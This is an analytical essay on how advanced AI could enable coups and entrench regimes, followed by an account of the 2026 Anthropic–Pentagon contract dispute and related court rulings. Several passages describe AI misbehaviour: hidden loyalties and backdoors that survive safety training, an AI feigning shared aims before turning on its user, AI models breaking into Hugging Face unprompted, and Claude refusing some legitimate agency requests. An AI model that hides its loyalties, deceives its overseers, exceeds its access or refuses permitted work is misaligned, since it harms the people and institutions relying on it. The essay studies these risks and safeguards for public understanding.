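Sheikh Hasina could use surveillance to find out who was protesting, but she needed soldiers to clear the streets, and they wouldn't do it. A Soviet coup failed for the same reason in August 1991, when the heads of the army, the KGB and the police tried to take over the government in Moscow. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. When General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese government imprisoned him and found commanders who would. But even a dictator has to find willing commanders and keep them content, because they can turn on him.

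In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove rulers' need for people's cooperation. They define an AI-enabled coup as a small group or a single person using advanced AI to seize or keep power illegitimately, and they think one could happen even in an established democracy.

### From loyal staff to loyal machines

Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to surpass the best human experts at skills that help people take power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading voters and breaking into computers. They also expect it to control robots that can do the work of soldiers and labourers. They estimate that by 2030 a developer that had trained such a system could run millions or even billions of copies day and night. By comparison, the American armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty. The estimate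 assumes that each copy needs no more computing power than a human brain, which is far from certain.

They then assume that governments and armies will give these systems jobs that people do now. An army that insisted on human soldiers might fear losing to one that didn't, and a war scare could cut testing short. If AI becomes this capable and institutions adopt it, three things could help someone stage a coup.

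The systems might be openly loyal to a leader. Developers decide in training whose instructions an AI system follows, whereas a soldier's conscience, family and friends also influence whom he obeys. Forethought thinks the loyalty is more likely to enter through an unsettled argument about wording, because it doesn't expect anyone to approve a robot that simply obeys the president. Suppose the president insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and lawyers insist that they obey the law. Under pressure to finish, the designers include both rules without saying which comes first, so nobody knows which one the robots will follow until the president gives an illegal order.

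The loyalty might instead be hidden, so that a system appears to serve the army or ministry that bought it while favouring somebody else. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model could keep a hidden behaviour through standard safety training. Forethought regards such demonstrations as crude, and in 2025 thought it would be very hard to build a hidden loyalty into a leading model without colleagues noticing. That protection would weaken if AI systems replaced the colleagues, and one generation of systems could then also pass the loyalty on to the next.

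A few people might have far better AI than everyone else. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies may be able to keep up. The first company whose AI can do AI research might get far ahead of the rest, and a government might merge the leading projects. A company may keep a dangerous model from most of its employees, but a chief executive or head of state could still demand access.

Any one of these three could be enough, so refuting one doesn't defeat the argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of AI this capable within a decade, and that each of the three would then have a 10% chance of leading to a coup. If they were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be 0.3 × (1 − 0.9³), or about 8%. Ruling out one of the three would lower this only to about 6%, while halving the chance of such capable AI would lower it to about 4%. The argument therefore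 depends most on the forecast of AI's abilities, which is also the hardest premise to check in advance.

### A military coup

Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough to carry out a coup in the past, provided that they kept the rest of the army from intervening. It describes four ways AI could supply such a force. A leader might give orders to robots designed to obey him, or a developer might use a loyalty hidden in the AI systems. A group with superior hacking tools might seize control of other people's weapons. Or somebody might secretly build a new force, though today that would take so many workers that one of them would probably reveal the plan.

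All four need robots or drones that can replace soldiers, and no army had these in 2026. Drones can find and strike targets with little human help, but people still launch, supply and repair them. A coup also requires someone to hold buildings, guard ministers and face crowds. Robots may get cheaper quickly. Forethought cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour in early 2025 and would cost less than $1 once factories make them in large numbers. The estimate doesn't show that today's robots could do a soldier's job.

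Current AI systems come closest in hacking, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. But breaking into one company is much easier than taking over several kinds of weapons at once, and armies have few autonomous weapons to hack.

AI could help someone stage a military coup without robots. Officers often decide whether to join a coup or stay in their barracks based on whether they think it will succeed. If most of them relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that the rest of the army had already joined. This would take a persuasive chatbot and officers who didn't check its claims, but not superhuman AI. It would be harder if officers used several AI systems or telephoned one another.

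### An elected leader who dismantles checks

A head of government who holds office legally can weaken the courts, the press and the electoral authorities one at a time. Officials can slow this down by refusing to help. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary. Richardson resigned, his deputy also refused to carry out the order, and the third most senior official in the department carried it out. The refusals caused a public outcry that helped to end Nixon's presidency. If software had carried out the order, there would have been no refusals to cause that outcry.

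Cheap AI labour could also help a leader punish critics under laws that governments now enforce only in part. Suppose that 30 tax returns in every 100 contain a mistake and the tax office has enough staff to examine only two. Software that examined all 100 would find the 30 with mistakes, and an official could then penalise only those filed by the leader's critics. Each penalty would be legal, so a court might struggle to see the pattern.

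Of the three routes, this one requires the least capable AI. Language models in 2026 can already read files, sort complaints and draft legal arguments on a large scale, and police use AI to find protesters. Nobody has shown that any AI can win landslides for a party through perfectly judged messages to voters, as Forethought imagines. Even without that ability, a leader who replaced enough officials with AI could weaken the checks on him, and the public might not notice because the change could look like an efficiency drive.

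### A company leader who takes over

The head of an AI company does not command an army, so he would need to subvert someone else's or build his own. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, a company's AI takes over its research, then the rest of its work, and raises trillions of dollars for factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has his robots make thousands of small drones, which he uses against officials.

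This route needs the most capable AI, since it must do all of a company's research, then its engineering and then its manufacturing, well enough that no employee or supplier could stop it. In late 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the programming at the leading companies, but people still decided what to research. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, so a sudden expansion would be hard to hide from the companies that own the data centres. A company that owned its chips, factories and data centres would have fewer outsiders to hide an expansion from.

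### Lock-in

Most regimes end because allies fall out, officers lose faith, foreign armies invade or the ruler dies, and someone who seized power would still face these threats. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, explains how AI could help a regime survive them. This could lead to lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as a regime, becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time.

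AI could reduce a ruler's dependence on people mainly because it can be copied. Religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy their texts exactly, but each generation of priests and judges reads them differently. A regime could save a copy of a loyal AI model and keep replacing its staff with fresh copies, whose loyalty wouldn't drift. AI could also search surveillance records for dissidents and perhaps detect lies, helping a ruler find out which of his remaining human allies were plotting against him. A government could use the same tools to catch people plotting a coup, so the technology doesn't favour only usurpers.

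Foreign threats have pushed rulers to change course before, as defeat in Crimea did in Russia. A regime that moved far enough ahead of other countries would have less to fear from them. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how this could happen. Suppose two countries grow along the same path, with one of them a unit of time ahead. At a constant growth rate, the leader stays ahead by the same proportion for ever, because

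e^(t + 1) / e^t = e, or about 2.7

Suppose instead that growth keeps speeding up, so that the size of each economy is e raised to the power t². Then

e^((t + 1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t + 1)

The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2, even though the follower later does everything the leader does. Rich countries have not grown like this in the past century, so the result depends on AI doing most of the research and building that speeds up growth.

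*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone doesn't show that people would be permanently disempowered, because the available ways of correcting it would also have to fail. Replacing officials with copies of a loyal AI would remove the check that disloyal staff provide, but it deals less well with a ruler's death. If the AIs obey the dead ruler's last instructions, they will eventually face a situation he didn't foresee, and if they obey an heir, several people will want to be the heir. AI staff that always followed orders would also keep carrying out a policy that was ruining the country. Even so, such a regime could last much longer than the Soviet Union did.

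### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Citizens could also lose influence over their governments without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states treat people tolerably well partly because they need them. Governments need people's votes, but they also depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and apply the law. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers gave their subjects a say because they needed their money and military service.

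Suppose a government raises 100 a year in tax, 80 from people's wages and spending and 20 from company profits. If a crackdown led a quarter of the population to strike or emigrate, the government would lose 20. If AI companies paid 80 and people paid 20, the same crackdown would cost it 5. The government would also have less reason to pay for schools, since it would no longer need skilled workers. Meanwhile, unemployed people would depend on payments from the state.

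A government can't badly mistreat the groups it recruits police and soldiers from, and those recruits can refuse orders. Judges and clerks also use discretion when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-written laws could become so complicated that citizens would need an AI to understand them.

Rulers could come to need people's cooperation less without anyone planning it. A state that automates its army and offices may gain on rivals that don't, and its citizens may at first like the results, which could include less crime and petty corruption. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this process.

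People who think AI could free rulers from needing their people's cooperation point to states that live on oil. These states need little tax revenue, and many are autocracies. The political scientist Michael Ross has found that oil makes a transition to democracy less likely. But in a 2011 study that followed countries back to 1800, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for resource wealth to cause autocracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. These cases suggest that a government can ignore its people more easily when it doesn't need them, though strong institutions may prevent this.

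Pensioners are a better counterexample than Norway. Most no longer work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, but politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. That protection lasts only while the government holds honest elections, and Kulveit and colleagues would reply that cancelling an election is less risky when nobody can strike or refuse to serve. Pensioners also have working children, who would be angry if a government abolished their parents' vote.

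*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) criticizes these gradual accounts for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stalled after learning to do half of all jobs, the government would still need the people who did the other half, and they could still strike. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI to become better than people at almost everything, though it doesn't have to happen quickly.

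### Whether the machines would obey

Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. He gives four reasons. First, AI systems can move across borders, which leaves even a state with a powerful security service open to attack from abroad. Second, AI systems can't be punished, so the threats of prison or worse that keep people in line in a police state would not deter an AI agent from leaking secrets or helping the opposition. Third, such states depend on loyalty, honour and sacrifice, which AI systems can only simulate. Finally, authoritarian governments often justify themselves by delivering economic growth, but if AI supplies that growth by making workers redundant, they will have more angry citizens to manage.

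Some of this overlooks what a ruler wants from his staff. He threatens soldiers because they have interests of their own, such as staying alive. A machine without such interests needs no threats, and if it misbehaves he can have it deleted or retrained. It doesn't need to feel loyal, as long as it does what he says. Veitch's argument is much stronger if AI systems do things nobody told them to do, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Someone plotting a coup needs his forces to do exactly as he planned on one day, so unpredictable machines would be a poor choice.

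A ruler who buys AI systems also has reason to worry about hidden loyalties. If outsiders can't tell whom a system really serves, he can't either, and the company or foreign state that made it might have kept control. He could build his own, but then he would depend on his engineers.

Whether making workers redundant strengthens rulers depends on which jobs disappear first. Software can already do part of a clerk's work, but robots can't yet do the work of riot police. A government could therefore face large numbers of unemployed people while still relying on police officers whose brothers and sisters were among them. During that period, AI would make rulers less secure, even if it made them more secure later, and would give them a reason to automate the police quickly.

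A related objection is that a coup leader might lose control of the AI that put him in power. Forethought accepts that this could happen. An AI that had only pretended to share his aims might help him take over the country and then remove him. An obvious risk of this would deter some plotters, but not all. A leader who expected to go to prison after losing an election might accept a one-in-five chance that the AI would turn on him. Everyone else would be in more danger than in an ordinary coup, since they would have lost their government whether the leader or the AI ended up in charge.

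### Rivals with their own AI

A coup leader's opponents would have AI too. Since early 2024 the lead has often passed from one company to another, and open-weight and Chinese models are only months behind. Forethought agrees that the risk of a coup is much lower when several projects have similar capabilities, but gives reasons one could pull ahead. Companies use their newest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release the ones best at hacking or weapons design. If AI began to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. A company could also hide how good its best model was.

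The objection that rivals would stop a coup works well against a company leader, who would have to outdo rival companies and the state, but less well against a president. If the army's robots obeyed him, a company with an equally capable model could do little to stop him, because it would have no soldiers in the capital. Foreign governments would have soldiers but might not risk a war to help another country's parliament, especially against a nuclear-armed state. Rivals can therefore do more to prevent a coup, by exposing the plan or refusing to supply the machines, than to reverse one.

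### Safeguards and how many exist

Forethought proposes different safeguards for different routes. Some have begun to appear, though mostly for other reasons.

| Route to power | Proposed safeguard | What existed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A leader commands military AI | Many officers share control, and the systems refuse unlawful orders | A Pentagon policy on human judgment, and some companies' rules for their own models |
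| Someone hides a loyalty in AI | Independent audits, and several suppliers | Research trials, promised audits, and several suppliers to the US military |
| Someone hacks military AI | Defenders get the best hacking tools first | Temporary limits on some powerful models |
| An elected leader weakens the checks on him | A ban on partisan use, and equal access for legislators of all parties | General rules on officials' conduct, but no equal access |
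| A company leader builds power in secret | Disclosure of internal models, protection for whistleblowers, and strong boards | A Californian law, and a voluntary promise of board committees |

Rules for military AI could limit each officer to commanding a small group of robots, so that a plotter would again have to persuade many people. Large operations might need several people's approval, and a court could have the power to veto them. Forethought also suggests that governments might ban autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could be used against an uprising, and might fit every weapon with a simple off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment.

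No country is known to have adopted these rules to prevent a coup. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive would help little if the commander were plotting the coup, and a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. The EU's AI Act is binding, but Veitch points out that it excludes military, defence and national security uses.

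Soldiers in the United States and many other countries must refuse orders that are clearly criminal. Some companies have written similar rules for their AI models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares them to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and says they should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company says some specialised ones don't fully fit it. Companies can also change their rules, and models don't always follow them.

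It is also hard to say what a machine that obeys orders within the law should do in a crisis. Suppose two candidates both claim to have won a presidential election, and each orders the army's robots to arrest the other. The robots could follow the intentions of the people who wrote their rules, but this would give those people enormous power. They could defer to a committee or a court, which could stage a coup of its own. Or they could interpret the law themselves, and a clever lawyer might find an unforeseen loophole. Forethought doesn't settle on any of these options, but recommends testing the systems beforehand on a vast number of such cases, including absurd ones.

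Forethought proposes that AI in government offices should never serve a party's interests. American law already limits what federal employees may do for a party while at work, though the president and vice president are exempt from the main statute, the Hatch Act. Under a July 2025 executive order, the language models that federal agencies buy should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The wording resembles Forethought's proposal, but the order doesn't protect the administration's opponents, because the administration both uses the models and decides what counts as neutral.

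An audit for hidden loyalties needs more access than most outsiders get. In a 2025 trial, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Because the researchers planted the aim themselves, the trial is weak evidence of what a secretive and better-equipped developer could hide. September's White House accord doesn't guarantee that the companies' outside auditors will see the training data or look for hidden loyalties.

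Access to the strongest systems is a harder problem, because sharing a model more widely also gives more people a chance to misuse it. Forethought would release tools for general planning and strategy to the public where possible, share hacking tools first with those who protect important computers, and keep weapons design secret but have several government bodies oversee it. It would also let legislators from every major party see what the most powerful models can do. Developers now voluntarily share new models with the US executive branch, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests some of them before release, but no US law gives the opposition in Congress the same access.

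Using several suppliers lets one company's system check another's. The US military had seven AI partners in July 2026, but only three of them, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, are usually counted among the frontier developers. Even with many contracts, the army could unintentionally depend on one supplier if every weapons maker used the same company's AI to write its software. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through paid connections in 2025, so a fault at one could affect many organisations at once. Menlo Ventures' figures for 2026 put the three companies' share of spending at 95%.

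Secret plans by a company leader would be easiest to stop if employees could report them. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some AI employees who report serious dangers. It also requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law defines catastrophe by deaths and damage, so a quiet attempt to take power might not count. Both this protection and Forethought's proposal for employees to keep influence over research become less useful as companies replace employees with AI.

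Forethought argues that even modest safeguards could prevent some attempts to seize power, although a president or chief executive who wanted to seize power would probably start by removing them. Its reason is that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only when power is within easy reach. It also argues that powerful people should want protection against each other, since none of them knows who will get the first chance. It expects some obstacles to survive a determined president, because a government can't rewrite a private company's contract terms on its own. Whether those terms survive depends on whether the company holds out when the government threatens its business.

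## Whether AI companies can restrain a government

In February 2026 the US government threatened to blacklist Anthropic over two terms in a contract, and the company did not give in. The dispute is the best test so far of whether an AI company can restrain a government. Two courts ruled differently, and the case was still open in late November.

### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude model in 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let the military use Claude for offensive hacking and foreign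 intelligence analysis, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company couldn't alter it, switch it off or see what officers asked it, so it depended on the government to keep its word.

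In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. An agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records of where people went and what they bought. Combining them into a file on every citizen would once have taken more analysts than the agency had. If software can do it overnight, "any lawful use" permits far more than legislators had in mind.

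### The February ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If he refused, the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

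Shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under those terms, a company that sold boots to the army could not have used Claude for its payroll. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work.

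The wider ban raised the cost of refusing. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, or at least 20 times as much. Anthropic had reason to estimate high. Even so, a company that can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer may not be able to afford to lose every firm that also sells to the Pentagon.

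Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, dropped Claude within days. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "we are very close here".

### The ruling in California

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended both directives and the label under one law, but left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the label under the other law. It did not want to supervise how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, and called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's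 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. To win on free speech, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government didn't dispute the deterrent effect. On the reason for the punishment, Michael had written in his memo that the risk rose when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

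The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin didn't believe this, partly because the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for about two years without treating them as a security risk. She also found that the government had punished the company without first letting it respond, that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, and that most of the civilian agencies had dropped it unlawfully. Officials conceded that Hegseth had no power to bar contractors from all dealings with the company, according to Mondaq. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority.

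### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. He also wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

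Both rulings can stand because the laws define a supply chain risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress wrote for military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
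| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated the company's rights | Made no difference to the decision |
| Practical effect | Blocks the label under this law, and the wider boycott | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and contracts |

The definitions don't explain the disagreement about motive. Lin and Katsas judged what the same officials did over the same few days, but Lin found retaliation and Katsas found a contract dispute. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but its account of motive is hard to reconcile with hers.

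They also drew different lessons from similar evidence. In 2025, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of their requests. Lin saw no malice in this and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. In Washington, where malice didn't matter, such refusals helped the Pentagon's case, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

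Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law also requires malicious intent and that the Pentagon therefore could not use it against a supplier that had been open about its limits. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness. Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box".

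Rao's concern is reasonable. A supplier could build a hidden loyalty into a model, and a government needs some way to exclude a company it distrusts without first proving a plot. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any AI supplier, and the secretary would decide which one to punish.

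### Since the rulings

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

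In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

For now, the Pentagon can forbid contractors to use Claude on Pentagon projects, but they can use it in their other work. Civilian agencies may also buy it. Administration officials disagree about Anthropic. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

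### Should a vendor set limits?

Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they can't remove Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander might have one system that wouldn't help choose targets and another that wouldn't operate in a country where its maker had customers, and would need legal advice on how each could be used. Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic proposed that the Pentagon phone the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, an Anthropic executive could have delayed a decision during a battle.

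Where to draw the line on autonomous weapons is also a policy question. For decades, navy ships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, because a person would be too slow. Elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide how much autonomy weapons should have.

The government could have bought from another company instead of punishing Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one of them. By trying to stop thousands of other companies from dealing with Anthropic, the government also warned its remaining suppliers that it might punish them too if they refused its demands.

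"Any lawful use" also gives less protection than it appears to, since the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, at least until somebody sues. President George W. Bush's lawyers approved wiretaps that bypassed the special court Congress had created. People who don't know the government is watching them have no reason to sue. A company that insists on its own limit adds a check that doesn't depend on the government's reading of the law.

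But the company chooses whom that check protects. Anthropic's limit covered Americans, and foreigners got no similar promise. Another company might protect nobody, or drop its limits if it needed money.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supported Anthropic in court, thinks neither Anthropic nor the Defense Department should decide how much surveillance Americans face. Its analyst Matthew Guariglia argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that a few powerful people shouldn't settle that question in closed contract talks. He blames Congress for leaving privacy to "the whims of private companies". A law would bind every supplier and every president, and courts could enforce it.

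This is the most convincing answer in the long run, but Congress has been slow to limit surveillance and has sometimes expanded it. Until Congress acts, the practical choice is between limits that companies set and whatever the executive considers lawful. Given that choice, company limits seem worth having, provided that the government can switch to another supplier.

### How easily rivals replaced Anthropic

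OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. One of Anthropic's partners, which had been spending millions of dollars a year on Anthropic's product, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. By July the military had seven other AI partners.

But OpenAI says it also prohibits using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It describes the role of companies as helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone". If the Pentagon accepted these limits from OpenAI, it is hard to see why it needed to blacklist Anthropic for them, which supports Lin's view that it was punishing criticism. The wording of OpenAI's terms may give officials more leeway, though.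 In a leaked memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but he was angry and had just lost the business.

Some parts of the government couldn't or wouldn't do without Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, and offered it for defensive computer security work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and NASA began using it, according to news reports that Lin cited. This weakened the government's case, because a customer rarely needs the latest product of a company it suspects of sabotage. It also suggests that a company's best protection is to have something the government wants and can't easily get from a rival.

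Refusing didn't ruin Anthropic. It went public in November, and Senator Bernie Sanders put its peak value at more than $2 trillion, Common Dreams reports. But Lin had suspended the boycott within a month. Nobody knows how many customers would have left if the boycott had lasted a year, or whether a smaller company could have paid for two lawsuits at once.

Employees of rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and technology trade associations also intervened. They had a practical reason, because their own company might be the next to refuse.

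### The president and Nvidia's board

Nvidia is larger than Anthropic, but its size may not make it more independent of the government. After November's scandal, which raised national security questions, the White House campaigned openly for Jensen Huang's return as chief executive. Nvidia's directors had turned him down days earlier, but on 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him, and they announced the decision the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

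Vice President Vance pressed Trump's case with Nvidia's directors over the weekend, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said. According to Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, Trump declined to confirm Semafor's report that he had telephoned into the board meeting, but his communications director called him "totally involved".

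Nvidia said it had received input from senior levels of the government and was confident that Huang's return posed no security risk. The government was therefore giving Nvidia's board assurances about Huang and the company while still investigating both. The FBI was looking into the alleged foreign intelligence links, and congressional committees were asking whether restricted chips had reached China. Nvidia also needs the administration's permission to sell its advanced chips in China, and it shares the revenue from those sales with the government.

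The directors may have changed their minds to please shareholders. Nvidia had lost about $1.5 trillion in market value by the Friday before the vote and regained $952 billion on the day of the announcement, according to figures that Common Dreams collected. A board that owed nothing to the president might have made the same choice. Nobody outside the boardroom can tell how much shareholders and the president each influenced the decision, but Trump claimed credit, and other boards have probably noticed.

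AI companies and the government depend on each other. Nvidia made up about 8% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in October. A fall in its share price hurts millions of pension savers and the president they blame, so Nvidia has a great deal of influence in Washington. It can use that influence to win favours, such as export licences, without ever using it to stop the government from doing harm. The journalist Zachary Basu called the intervention "a de facto bailout of the AI industry".

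### An earlier refusal

Companies have faced a harder version of Anthropic's choice before. In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, about the PRISM programme. Under a 2008 law, the government could send an American internet company the email address of a foreign target, and the company had to hand over the messages to and from that address, including those Americans had sent to the target. The documents listed nine services, including those of Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple.

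Yahoo had challenged demands that the government made under an earlier, temporary law, but the secret surveillance court ruled against it in 2008. The government then asked the court to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day if it didn't comply, and Yahoo gave in. It also lost its appeal. The public learned of the threatened fine only in 2014, when officials released the court papers.

Anthropic was refusing a sale, which a company can do if it accepts losing the customer. Yahoo was resisting a legal order, and a company under a court order has to comply or pay fines. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, Anthropic might have been closer to Yahoo's position, although a court would first have had to decide whether the act covers a model's safeguards.

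Secrecy mattered as much. Yahoo couldn't tell its users what it was fighting, so they couldn't complain to Congress or move to a competitor that was also resisting. Anthropic argued in public, so its customers, its rivals' employees and 149 former judges could support it. Hegseth's announcement on social media also gave Lin much of her evidence of retaliation. A more careful official could have dropped Claude quietly and left the company little to sue over.

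After Snowden's disclosures, the companies changed some of their behaviour. Google, which already planned to encrypt the traffic between its data centres, sped up the work in June 2013. Yahoo announced similar encryption that November, after the Washington Post reported that the NSA was copying the two companies' data from cables abroad. Encryption could make secret collection harder, but the companies still had to hand over the data required by the law behind PRISM, which Congress renewed in 2018 and again in 2024.

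### What private ownership adds

Private ownership gave Anthropic legal protection that a state laboratory would lack. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their jobs. If Amodei had run a government laboratory and criticised the Pentagon's plans in that role, the president could probably have dismissed him, and he would have had no claim like the one Anthropic won in California. A private company can also keep serving other customers after a dispute with the government.

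The theory that dispersed ownership checks rulers applies better to censorship than to surveillance. An official who wants to remove an opinion from every chatbot has to win over every company, but a government that wants to watch its citizens needs only one willing supplier.

Suppose six companies each have a 70% chance of refusing an improper request and decide independently. If censorship requires all six to agree, the chance that they do is 0.3⁶, or less than 0.1%. If surveillance requires only one company's help, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Having several suppliers protects an army against a hidden loyalty in one company's model, but it also makes it easier to replace a company that refuses.

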